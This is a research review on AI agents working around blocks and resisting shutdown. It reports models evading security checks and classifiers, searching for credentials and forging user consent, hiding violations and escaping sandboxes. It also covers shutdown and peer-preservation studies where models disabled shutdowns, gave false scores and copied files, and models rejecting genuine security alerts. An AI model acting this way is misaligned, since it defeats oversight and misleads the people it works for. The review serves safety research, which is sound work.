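A model might pursue reward for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as preventing further training from changing its goals. A model that pursues only the reward for its present task has little reason to avoid being shut down afterwards, but one that pursues reward to protect a longer-term goal may have a reason to stay in operation. The grader gap can't distinguish between the two, since both would do what they predict the grader will reward.

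Some people who saw o3's late traces concluded that the model just wanted reward on the current task, and found this reassuring. In the discussion of the toy environment, one of the researchers replied that nobody could tell what the model wanted. The usual way to find out would be an honesty test, which offers the model a chance to misbehave that a schemer would turn down for fear of being caught. But in almost any such test, the model reasoned at length about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted, and the resulting trace fit nearly any motive.

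A commenter thought the number test already amounted to an honesty test. Giving an even number when the user asked for an odd one is a crude and visible violation, so a model with a secret long-term plan would be foolish to do it, because it would prompt developers to train the behaviour away. On this view, following the hint is evidence that the model has few goals beyond the immediate reward.

The researcher had several answers. The model often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that the testers secretly wanted it to follow the hint. It had not yet gone through safety training, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from being caught. Even a schemer might correctly judge that no company would pay for major retraining over a silly answer in a toy test. The researcher also suggested that a model might first seek reward to serve a long-term goal and then, because this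 worked well, keep seeking it as a rule of thumb without thinking about the goal again, which would be close to a cached conclusion.

The commenter also believed that safety training had mostly stopped o3 from chasing reward, and had done so for the right reasons. The researcher disagreed, saying that the released model still cheated on some tasks and that part of its improvement came from recognizing alignment tests.

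The commenter's point has some force in the case of a careful, consistent schemer, but o3's traces don't look careful or consistent. The researcher doesn't believe o3 was covertly pursuing a long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks. The two disagree mainly about whether the same evidence would be reassuring in a more capable model, and the researcher's caution on that question seems justified.

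### How close this comes to arguments for continuing

Thinking about the grader can lead an agent either to continue or to stop, depending on what the agent believes about the grader. A blocked agent that thinks "the grader only checks the output file" might invent a file, while one that thinks "the grader rewards honest reports" might stop and explain the problem.

Training can reinforce thoughts about the grader more often than arguments against shutdown, because every attempt in reinforcement learning has a grader but few are likely to include an operator who wants to stop the run. Thoughts about the grader could therefore become common even if arguments against shutdown do not.

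The sandbagging test comes closest to a continuation argument, because OpenAI won't deploy the model if it scores high. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that when the released o3 deliberately scored low, it appeared to do so at least partly because of the consequences for its deployment or its abilities. But low scoring rose between the end of capabilities training and release, a period that included safety training, so the increase is not clear evidence about outcome reward.

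Anthropic's tool has also produced a few descriptions directly about stopping and continuing. When Opus 5 wrote notes for its own future sessions, the tool described them in terms of "self-preservation", though Anthropic adds that the wording was descriptive and never expressed a wish to survive. In another case, a user asked Mythos 5 to search a collection of papers exhaustively, and it gave up after one query. The model didn't write down its reasons for stopping, but Anthropic found that the tool's descriptions referred to a nearly exhausted token budget. A counter in front of the model showed that it still had 2.43 million tokens left.

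## How do agents reason when something blocks the task?

Mythos 5 gave up its search too early, but in most published incidents agents keep going when they should stop. When they meet a missing permission, a broken tool or an impossible request, they look for another way to finish, often for reasons that would be sensible in slightly different circumstances. An especially clear theme in staff feedback on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, was that the model kept trying to get past obstacles when it should have waited for a person.

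### How often agents work around a block

Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models and found that Mythos Preview made most of its attempts to get around restrictions when it lacked the access a job needed, or when an outage or bug blocked the job. For example, an agent without a login for a messaging service sometimes looked for one. The attempts that the monitoring caught were never subtle and often failed.

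In July, Anthropic reported a similar rate for Claude Opus 5. In September, it reported a similar rate for Claude Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. It also added a test in which a computer task opens on a login screen and nobody has supplied a password.

| Model | Situation | Behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 | Use inside Anthropic | Trying to get around a restriction | Under 0.01% of monitored completions |
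| Mythos Preview | Reinforcement learning | Escalating its access when blocked | About 0.2% of episodes |
| All production Claude models | Login screen, no password | Guessing or seeking credentials | 100% of attempts |
| Mythos 5.1 | Login screen, no password | More serious tampering | About 20% of attempts |

The 0.01% is a share of all monitored completions (single responses from the model), including those where nothing blocked the task. If one completion in a thousand met a real block, that rate would mean one workaround for every ten blocks. Anthropic doesn't give a rate per block for everyday use, but it says that during training, Mythos Preview rarely tried to get past network restrictions, even where this would have helped. It tried in about 0.05% of all episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

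Mythos Preview also did well in a simulation where it had to finish a difficult job under time pressure with nobody to ask. It took a destructive action 0.3% of the time and gave up too easily 0.5% of the time.

### Four reasons for carrying on

Four considerations account for most of the published cases. Each is sound in some ordinary work.

| Consideration | Sound when | A rationalization when |
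|---|---|---|
| Another route exists | The agent already has permission to use that route | Somebody closed the first route on purpose |
| The block is an error | The agent reports it or has authority to fix it | The agent treats the error as permission |
| The user would want this | The user would still want it after hearing the method | The user wants the result but would object to the method |
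| Permission was implied | The step is a normal part of what the user asked for | The agent has to add to what the user said |

Anthropic publishes only excerpts from the traces, so this sorting relies partly on what the agents did.

In one training task, Mythos Preview had to delete files as part of a change, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool. It emptied the files instead. This was a valid solution, and plenty of programmers would have done the same. But the agent couldn't rule out that someone had withheld the tool deliberately, so it should at least have told the user that it had emptied the files instead of deleting them.

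Another agent had to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but it had no signing credentials. It correctly reported this. When the user replied, "But you did it before!", the agent searched the machine for credentials that nobody had given it. The reply showed that signing had once been possible, which was a good reason to check whether a setting had changed, but it did not give the agent permission to take any credentials it could find.

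Agents are often right when they believe a block is an error. A faulty security check was once stopping all of Fable 5.1's version-control commands, and the model reworded a routine command so that the check wouldn't recognize it. The command was harmless, but if an agent can decide for itself when a check is broken, the check restrains the agent only when the agent agrees with it. A near-final version of the model went further during a temporary outage of the classifier that approves agents' commands. It wrote a script for getting around future outages and saved it for reuse.

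Anthropic gives agents impossible requests, such as forwarding an email that doesn't exist, to test the reasoning that "the user would want this." The agent should tell the user that the email doesn't exist and ask what to do. Some models instead write the missing email themselves and forward it, though the user presumably didn't want a made-up email sent.

In the strangest cases, Fable 5.1 had implied permission to act but invented explicit statements from the user. One user told it to "post" a code review. Fable 5.1 passed the job to a second agent, which refused because the user had not instructed it directly. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent with a message written as the user, claiming to have written the comments and telling the agent not to ask for further confirmation. The user had said neither. In another case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied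 a quotation that the user had never written.

In the code-review case, Fable 5.1 worked out during the task how to get past a refusal. Its reasoning was competent, but the trace doesn't address the question it should have considered, which was whether the user had agreed to the message. The model noted that the second agent had refused because "a peer's message isn't consent", and reasoned that a new agent might treat the same words as coming from the user. The invented quotation is harder to interpret, because the model wrote it to satisfy a check and may not have believed it.

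Asking the user would have settled most of these cases. The agents often started from something true, such as that a check was broken or that the user wanted the job done, and wrongly inferred that they had permission that only a person could give.

### What the traces left out

Anthropic also examined Mythos Preview's activations during some incidents. It looked for features, which are patterns of activation associated with particular concepts, and again used a tool to describe the activations in English. These analyses covered early versions of the model, which misbehaved more than the final one.

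While the model searched for signing credentials, features related to security risk were active, as were features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback method. The tool also described the plan as risky. Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model represented the search as wrong, and speculates that the model's drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk.

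In another case, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a setting that would switch off permission checks. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned to leave a place in the script where the user could add the setting. Its text did not mention evasion, but features for evasion, secrecy and breaking policy were active. The English descriptions suggested that it nevertheless considered the workaround legitimate because the task required it. Anthropic concludes that the model represented that it was circumventing a check, without necessarily thinking this was wrong. The classifier also blocked the new plan, and the model stopped.

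The clearest conflict between a stated reason and the activations comes from an agent that lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and made the code delete itself afterwards. The agent wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, but the tool described its activations as a cleanup to avoid detection. Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding agent, and none in the final model.

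Such descriptions can be wrong, and Anthropic chose these transcripts because something had gone wrong in them. Still, the features seem to respond to events. In one episode, the model accidentally came across an answer it wasn't supposed to see. No worrying features were active when it wrote the careless search, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared.

Recognizing that an action breaks a rule can also keep a model from taking it. When Anthropic strongly amplified a feature for unsafe code during the credential search, the model more often refused to continue. Weakening the same feature also reduced the searching, but the model then continued the task by ordinary means without considering the search.

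Written reasoning usually helped as well. When Anthropic cut off real transcripts just before a destructive action and had the model continue, it was less likely to do damage if it stopped to think. Adding activation patterns for calm or relaxation made the model think less and take destructive actions more often, while patterns for frustration or caution had the opposite effect. In many of the incidents, the model took an unwanted step without much apparent reflection, which is closer to a reflex or a cached conclusion than to an argument for continuing.

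### Completing the task by unwanted means

Anthropic is fairly confident that in the Mythos Preview incidents the model was, at least loosely, trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing a separate hidden goal. It says the same of the workarounds by Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. If this is right, an agent should have no reason to continue once the task ends.

There is decent evidence for it. Whenever Anthropic saw Mythos Preview get onto the internet against the rules during training, the model used the access only for its task. In one of thousands of trials in an outside partner's test, Fable 5.1 read files beyond its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it. It did not try to hide this and changed nothing outside the test.

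Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely than Opus 5 to skip a required human approval, but slightly less likely to probe its limits when the task gave it no reason to. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model is overeager to finish tasks rather than seeking control for its own sake. The comparison is still the right one, because a control-seeking agent should probe its limits even when nothing is blocking it.

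One incident is harder to explain as an attempt to complete the task. A simulated user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to escape a sandbox and send a message to the researcher. The model did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Anthropic sees this as an effort to demonstrate success. That may be right, but if completing the task includes demonstrating success afterwards, it is hard to say what would count against the explanation. The cover-ups are also hard to explain this way, since hiding a violation helps the work get accepted more than it helps get the work done. They may have more to do with the thoughts about graders that large training runs can encourage.

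Anthropic never saw a subtle bypass attempt, but those are the ones its monitors would be most likely to miss. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview argues that earlier models were too poor at concealment to have hidden a consistent harmful goal through so much use. It gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability was larger. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic found stronger covert abilities in Mythos 5.2, released in November, but not strong enough to change its conclusions.

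Testing before release has also missed serious problems. Anthropic delayed most internal use of Mythos Preview for a 24-hour review, which found no sign of consistent harmful goals. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff used the model for real work. In September, the company still listed very long sessions and impossible tasks among the possible blind spots of its automated tests.

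Even if the reading is correct, it doesn't limit the damage. A researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation that was no longer useful. Despite warnings to be careful, the model shut down similar evaluations for every user.

### Reward, human text, ability and prompts

The best evidence that outcome reward encourages workarounds comes from a small share of Mythos 5.1's training tasks, which opened on a login screen without supplying a password. Anthropic found that these tasks rewarded guessing. If reporting the problem earned nothing, these tasks are examples of the blocked agent with $r=0$. Anthropic then built a test from environments that had not shown the problem in training, and the models looked for credentials there too.

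But every production Claude model guessed, including those released before Mythos 5.1. The earlier models may have trained on similar tasks, because Anthropic had not rechecked its older environments after improving its checks. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with a model that never trained on such tasks, so the test doesn't establish how much of the guessing they caused.

Anthropic compared the pretrained version of Mythos Preview with the final one. It took transcripts in which the final model misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both models continue. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness were more common in the final model, while concealment and destructive actions were somewhat less common. The comparison covers everything that happened after pretraining, including fine-tuning and safety training, so it can't isolate the effect of outcome reward. The transcripts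 might also have contained subtle signs of misbehavior before the cutoff, which may have made the pretrained model more likely to misbehave.

Anthropic also searched the training data for phrases and commands that appeared in the misbehaviour. In some cases it found examples that had reinforced closely related actions. It had much less success explaining the changes through general internal mechanisms. At least some workarounds may therefore be fairly specific habits.

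Human-written text is another likely source, since many of the behaviours were already present in the pretrained model. In the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic also says that rewarding long-range planning could in theory indirectly teach a model to seek power, even if every rewarded outcome was harmless. It looked for training environments where gaining resources or influence would help a model earn reward, and found none that scored highly on this. This search does little to rule out narrower lessons, such as getting past a login screen to finish a task.

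A model's ability affects which behaviors a reward can reinforce. Anthropic had tested some of its computer-use environments with older models that couldn't find certain hacks. A newer model found them and was rewarded. In the earlier notation, $p$ had risen above zero, so training could reinforce the hacks. About half of the computer-use environments rewarded hacking or made it possible. Anthropic temporarily removed these from future runs and added others that discourage hacking.

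Ability alone doesn't determine how often a model works around a block. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and the more capable Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Changes to the training environments could explain part of the fall, but we can't tell from the figures which change was responsible. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than earlier Claude models did, so it may behave differently in real use.

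Prompts also affect this behaviour but don't fully control it. In computer-use tests, Mythos Preview responded better than its predecessors to instructions against improvised solutions, but during training such instructions didn't always stop it from escalating its access. After the partner's sandbox incident, Anthropic concluded that models without clear boundaries will use every tool available, sometimes in surprising ways.

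To separate these causes, a developer would need to train two copies of a checkpoint on the same blocked tasks and prompts, and reward honest reports for only one copy. None of Anthropic's findings on workarounds comes from such a comparison.

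## What do models say when they are about to be shut down?

Models about to be shut down mostly write that they have to finish the task. The agents in Anthropic's incidents were usually blocked by a missing permission or a broken tool, but in shutdown experiments the obstacle is the end of the model's own run. Even then, the models that resist seldom mention survival in their explanations. This evidence is incomplete because some companies hide their models' reasoning traces and few researchers have counted how often each reason appears.

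### The Palisade experiments

Palisade Research, an independent AI safety organization, gave models a list of easy math problems and a command for fetching them one at a time. Partway through, models saw a notice that the next request would shut down the computer they were running on, which would leave the list unfinished. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it prevented the shutdown so that it could keep working on the problems.

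*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes resisted shutdown, but at very different rates. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction about shutdown. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

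The highest rate under an explicit instruction was 97%. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* attributes this figure to Grok 4, with the instruction in the system prompt. Together, the two accounts give this picture of Grok 4:

| Instruction about shutdown | Trials in which Grok 4 resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 92.6% |
| Allow it (user's message) | 72% |
| Allow it (system prompt) | 97% |
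| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over "literally any other instruction" | 2% |

Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt. This surprised the researchers, because OpenAI trains its models to rank system prompt instructions above what a user types. They could not explain the result.

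*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, concludes that even a firmly worded instruction is only another consideration for the model to weigh. The 97% result fits that conclusion, but the last row of the table suggests that wording can sometimes outweigh almost everything else, even in the most resistant model.

### The reasons they gave

OpenAI doesn't show outsiders its models' full traces, so Palisade Research asked the models afterwards to explain what they had done. Palisade reports that in many instances the models said they had prevented the shutdown because they needed to complete the task. One wrote that "without doing so the task could not be completed". Palisade gave no percentage for how often the models cited this reason or survival.

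The explanations models give afterwards are weak evidence of what they considered beforehand. Some models claimed to have followed an instruction to prevent the shutdown, when the instruction had been to allow it. Others explained that they were putting the developer's instructions above the user's, but one such model resisted even more often when the instruction to allow shutdown came from the developer.

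The evidence on Gemini 2.5 Pro is better because its developer could read its traces. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 investigation by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, used a similar test with a stricter standard. They counted the model as compliant only if its next action was to request another problem, which would trigger the shutdown. Trying to save its results or submit its answers early counted as non-compliance.

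By this standard, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 episodes. When the user warned in the first message that a shutdown notice might come and that the model must allow it, compliance rose to 84%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda report that whenever the model still failed to comply, it wrote in its trace that it needed a way to complete its main task, or at least to avoid losing its progress. They don't report how often the traces mentioned survival.

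Many traces also contained the thought that the shutdown notice might be part of the real challenge. A language model counted this thought, and people checked a sample of its decisions. It appeared in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without the advance warning and in 89% of those with it. As shares of all episodes, that works out as follows:

| | No advance warning | Advance warning |
|---|---|---|
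| Did not comply, suspected a puzzle | 31% | 14% |
| Did not comply, no such suspicion | 62% | 2% |
| Complied | 7% | 84% |

The warning therefore almost eliminated non-compliance when the model didn't suspect a puzzle, but only about halved it when the model did. A model that suspects a puzzle may read an instruction to allow shutdown as one of the puzzle's rules, or as a distraction from the real test. This resembles o3's guesses about what its graders secretly wanted.

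One commenter thought the advance warning was already clear, and asked whether you would hide your pen if someone told you to take a mathematics quiz and let anybody who asked for your pen take it. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that an escape room was a fairer comparison, because the problems were trivially easy and were followed by a dramatic announcement. A player who hears that picking up the key will end the game might well assume that the real puzzle is how to get the key anyway. The traces support the researcher's reading of what Gemini was thinking, but that reading is less reassuring as a defence of the behaviour, because an agent in real use could also mistake a genuine shutdown for a puzzle.

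### A clearer instruction

Google DeepMind next told Gemini that allowing the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions. The new prompt also told it to keep requesting problems after the notice, because it had sometimes stopped acting altogether in an attempt to accept the shutdown. Compliance rose to 100% across 1,000 episodes. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes each.

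The researchers then told Gemini that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model, and it still complied every time. In a further test, they went back to the original instructions but sent the shutdown request only after each model had submitted its answers. All three models complied in every episode.

That last test is the best evidence against a strong survival drive. A model that wanted to keep running for its own sake would lose just as much by shutting down after the task as during it. The researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't rule out a weak preference, and zero cases in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

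A one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, found the same pattern in Palisade's environment. With Palisade's instruction, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With the DeepMind wording it never resisted, although a model that resists 1% or 2% of the time could easily show no resistance in 100 runs.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but didn't always eliminate it. When Google DeepMind tested Palisade's instructions in its own environment, they worked less well than Google DeepMind's wording. Both teams therefore found that small changes in wording have large effects. Results this sensitive to wording are a poor basis for claiming a survival drive, but they are also worrying for anyone who writes instructions for an agent and can't test every phrasing.

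Some of Palisade's evidence does suggest that models resist shutdown in order to survive. In its first experiments, in 2025, models resisted substantially more when Palisade warned them in the prompt that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Palisade thought the models probably recognized this as fiction. The threat of replacement had no effect on Gemini once the instructions were clear, so any preference for survival in these models is probably weak enough for a clear instruction to override.

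A commenter on those first experiments suggested that reasoning models behave as if they were still in training and a hidden grader would score them at the end of the episode. The commenter rewrote the prompt so that the model would earn points for its task until a shutdown notice arrived, and then only for shutting down. With this prompt, the warning about never running again made no appreciable difference. The test was informal, and the commenter had adjusted the prompt using two of the models. Still, the result fits what outcome-based training rewards, since an unfinished list of problems would normally score nothing.

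### This task or any task

Nanda distinguishes two kinds of instrumental reasoning, or reasoning about what would help achieve a goal. In the narrow kind, a model sees that shutdown would prevent it from completing its task and concludes that it should avoid shutdown for as long as that is true. The general kind would be a tendency, produced by reinforcement learning, for the model to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override this. Nanda thinks narrow reasoning and instruction-following fully explain the Palisade results. The results don't rule out a general tendency, but Nanda sees no evidence for one in them.

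A critic in the discussion of the DeepMind post rejected the distinction, arguing that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal. A model could therefore resist shutdown without a lasting wish to survive, just by recognizing in each new session that stopping would hurt its current goal. The critic expects this reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. On this view, researchers should measure how strong the reasoning is, and they learn little by showing that an explicit instruction can override it, because developers can't write an instruction for every harmful action that might help with a goal.

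Nanda agreed that models would probably reason this way but disagreed about how dangerous it would be. If the goal comes from the prompt, the developer can also put limits there and give them priority, but a goal that persists across sessions would be much harder to control. Nanda called this a crux.

Another participant asked whether a general line such as "your real goal is to obey the intent of the user" would have stopped the resistance. The other side said no, because the model was in a strange situation and didn't know what the user intended. This is a weakness in Nanda's position, because the instruction that worked specified the exact conflict in advance, and developers will often fail to foresee such conflicts.

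In this report's terms, the narrow reasoning Nanda describes is a live derivation, and the general tendency is close to a cached conclusion. Neither side discusses a cached derivation. On the Palisade task, a cached derivation would look exactly like narrow reasoning, because stopping did leave the problems unsolved.

Jeffrey Ladish, one of the three Palisade authors, says his team and Nanda's disagree less than readers suppose. He says both attribute the resistance substantially to something like a drive to complete tasks rather than to an overall survival motive, which Palisade never claimed to have found. He does dispute that giving shutdown precedence over all other instructions solves the problem, because some models still resisted in Palisade's tests with that wording.

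Ladish adds that such experiments can prove a behaviour exists without explaining it, and that it matters how hard researchers searched for a prompt that produces it. Palisade found the resistance on roughly its second try.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophic risk from the Palisade results. The mathematics problems were harmless, the experiment used a single task, most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions removed much of it. These are fair reasons not to predict catastrophe. They are less relevant to whether training has given models a habit of putting the task first, because behavior on a harmless task is good evidence about that habit.

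### Protecting another model

In harsher tests, models have sometimes reasoned about staying in operation. Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where an employee planned to shut them down, and News Ghana describes a trace in which a model justified an extreme act because it would keep the model running. But *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found in March that results like these came largely from prompts that stressed the goal's importance, and that the rate fell almost to zero without such language.

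*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz presented at the ICML conference in 2026, is harder to explain this way. It tested whether a model would protect another model without being asked. All eight models tested did so in some form, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

In a typical scenario, the model works for a fictional company and must score another agent's answers. Under company policy, an agent that scores below a certain threshold will be shut down, and the honest score is below it. The model learns from a memory file that it has played 47 rounds of trust games with this agent, its "peer". The file describes the peer as cooperative, mixed or uncooperative, depending on the version. Models gave false scores, disabled the shutdown or copied the peer's files to another server, at rates of up to 99%. They did this most for cooperative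 peers but sometimes for uncooperative ones too.

The reasons they gave had little to do with finishing the assigned task, which, done honestly, would have led to the peer's shutdown. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up to the study, includes the transcript of a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro saved its peer's files and cited "the high trust score and long-term cooperative relationship" in its final report. Kahn reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly, called the shutdown "unethical" and argued that its peer deserved an appeal.

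Models also resisted their own shutdown more when they had a peer. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average with a peer present and 1% without. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its shutdown would make the peer "lose its partner", which is an argument for staying in operation for the peer's benefit rather than its own. In a separate controlled experiment, *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found that mentioning a peer raised self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash.

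The standard prompt told models to continue until they had no further actions to take and not to end the task before completing it. It also told them they needed no permission. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, nevertheless told Kahn that the prompts didn't stress the importance of completing the task. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* reproduces the prompt's instructions and describes a version of the experiment that omits them. The instructions could have encouraged models to act on their own initiative, but they are less plausible as the whole explanation for the models' behavior, because they pushed models towards the task they undermined.

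The models may also have recognized the set-up as fiction. *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* mentions critics who raised this with the news site Axios. A memory file full of trust scores, followed by a decision about the same partner, strongly hints at the story's purpose. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, responded to misreadings of the work by saying, "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation". Song says the team doesn't know the cause. It could be role-play, patterns from the training text, or models applying their safety training against harm too broadly.

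Another team's replication favours an explanation that isn't specific to AI. The effect went in the same direction in most scenarios, but models protected a human employee at risk of being fired about as much as an AI peer at risk of shutdown. The team also sorted the traces from runs in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, and in 99% of them the model noticed the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead.

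In the peer experiments, models argued fluently against a shutdown even when they had no unfinished task. This weakens the idea that all such arguments come from a drive to complete tasks. It doesn't connect them to outcome-based training in particular, since models could have learned them from stories about loyalty to a partner, which are common in human writing.

### Newer models at ordinary work

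In the broadest recent test, models rarely resisted shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a shutdown request at ten different points in recordings of agents doing programming and command-line work. The model under test could check the request's digital signature before deciding whether to comply. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, models failed to comply in 3.6% of cases on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% in SWE-chat's recordings of real developers at work, and 0.8% on the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to comply in at most 0.3% of cases on all three. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

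A language model labelled each non-compliant response with one stated reason:

| Reason the model gave | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that the request is genuine | 38.6% | 20.7% | 7.8% |
| No reason | 23.9% | 9.1% | 52.1% |
| Puts the task before stopping | 22.0% | 25.8% | 12.0% |
| Work is almost done | 5.4% | 8.0% | 14.4% |
| Takes the request as a deadline | 0.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
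| Agrees to stop, but chooses "defer" | 0.0% | 18.5% | 1.8% |
| Other | 9.3% | 17.1% | 7.8% |

The two reasons about unfinished work, putting the task first and being almost done, together account for about a quarter to a third of cases. The table has no row for survival, so if any model gave it as the main reason, that case must be under "other", which makes up at most about one test in 300, even on Terminal-Bench. Because each case has only one label, the table wouldn't show whether a model mentioned survival alongside another main reason.

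On SWE-bench, more than half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason, so they contained no argument for continuing. They look more like a reflex or a cached conclusion, unless the model reasoned in a trace that its response didn't include.

Some models responded to a request to stop by hurrying to finish. After a warning that it had used 95% of its token budget and must terminate, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In another test, it confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but postponed shutting down because its finished work was "unsubmitted". On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the model had verified the request. Models resisted least when they were told that the requesting team had cancelled the task, as we would expect if unfinished work is an important reason for resisting.

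Doubt about who sent a shutdown request can be sensible, because an outsider could easily sabotage an agent that obeys every message telling it to stop. Biyani and colleagues also ran the tests with no signature to check, and Fable 5's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23.0%. But when they planted unauthorized shutdown requests in files the agents were reading, Fable 5 stopped for only one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26.

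What a model says can also be an excuse, or at least function as one. In *SysAdmin* (2026), the system prompt gave models a code that would identify a genuine security alert. Claude Opus 4.6 still rejected 60% to 70% of alerts carrying the code. It argued that an attacker must have stolen the code, because the alert had arrived as a user message. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for signed credentials, while Grok 4 called the alerts attempts to override its safety instructions. Each model gave the same kind of reason across all four versions of the prompt. That consistency suggests a stored argument, although a model that weighed the same evidence afresh each time might also reach the same answer.

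In October, OpenAI disclosed a case involving an internal model that was working as a researcher's assistant. According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance, and considered setting up an outside job to restart itself. It decided against this, saved handover notes and warned the researcher about the interruption. It also asked for a missing access key, and once it had the key, it moved itself to the new system.

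OpenAI's Marcus Williams said this did not amount to misalignment, but that a model that considers and prepares for its own shutdown could make other incidents more serious. A conscientious assistant would leave such notes and a warning before an outage. The restart might have had the same purpose, but IT之家 doesn't report the model's stated reason for considering it.

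## Does outcome-based training make arguments for continuing more common?

The evidence so far doesn't show that outcome-based training makes arguments for continuing more common. In the one study that follows a single model through this kind of training, a related kind of reasoning was less common at the end than at the start. However, the training tasks gave the model no reason to argue for staying in operation, and the measurement has serious weaknesses.

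Earlier work gave reasons to expect an increase. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Palisade suggested that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding might partly explain the shutdown resistance in its experiments. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. But human feedback training rewards responses that people like, not correct results, and the models were only answering questionnaires.

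### Comparing finished models

Most researchers who study this question use InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios. Yufei He and colleagues built it in 2025 to test whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals, which are goals that help with almost any other goal, such as staying in operation. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. In one, an AI system organizing a climate conference learns that influential sceptics plan to attend, and is asked to include any steps that humans might not notice. A second model then judges whether the response contains the unwanted reasoning.

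Comparing finished models on such a test is a weak way to study the effects of outcome-based training. A reasoning model and an ordinary chat model usually differ in fine-tuning data, safety training and often size, as well as in how much reinforcement learning they received. Any of these could explain a difference in their scores.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) made a closer comparison using three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 at each of two sizes. Base is the pretrained model, Instruct is tuned to follow requests, and Thinking is tuned for long reasoning. Each scenario ended with a short instruction either to finish the objective without interruption or to be open and comply with overrides.

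| Qwen3 version | Urged to finish | Told to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

When urged to finish, the Thinking model gave more instrumental responses than Instruct at the smaller size and fewer at the larger. These differences were about ten points, while changing the added sentences shifted the same models' rates of instrumental responses by 68 to 79 points. The Base models also gave instrumental responses most of the time when urged to finish, so a model can give them before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

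### One model at sixteen points in its training

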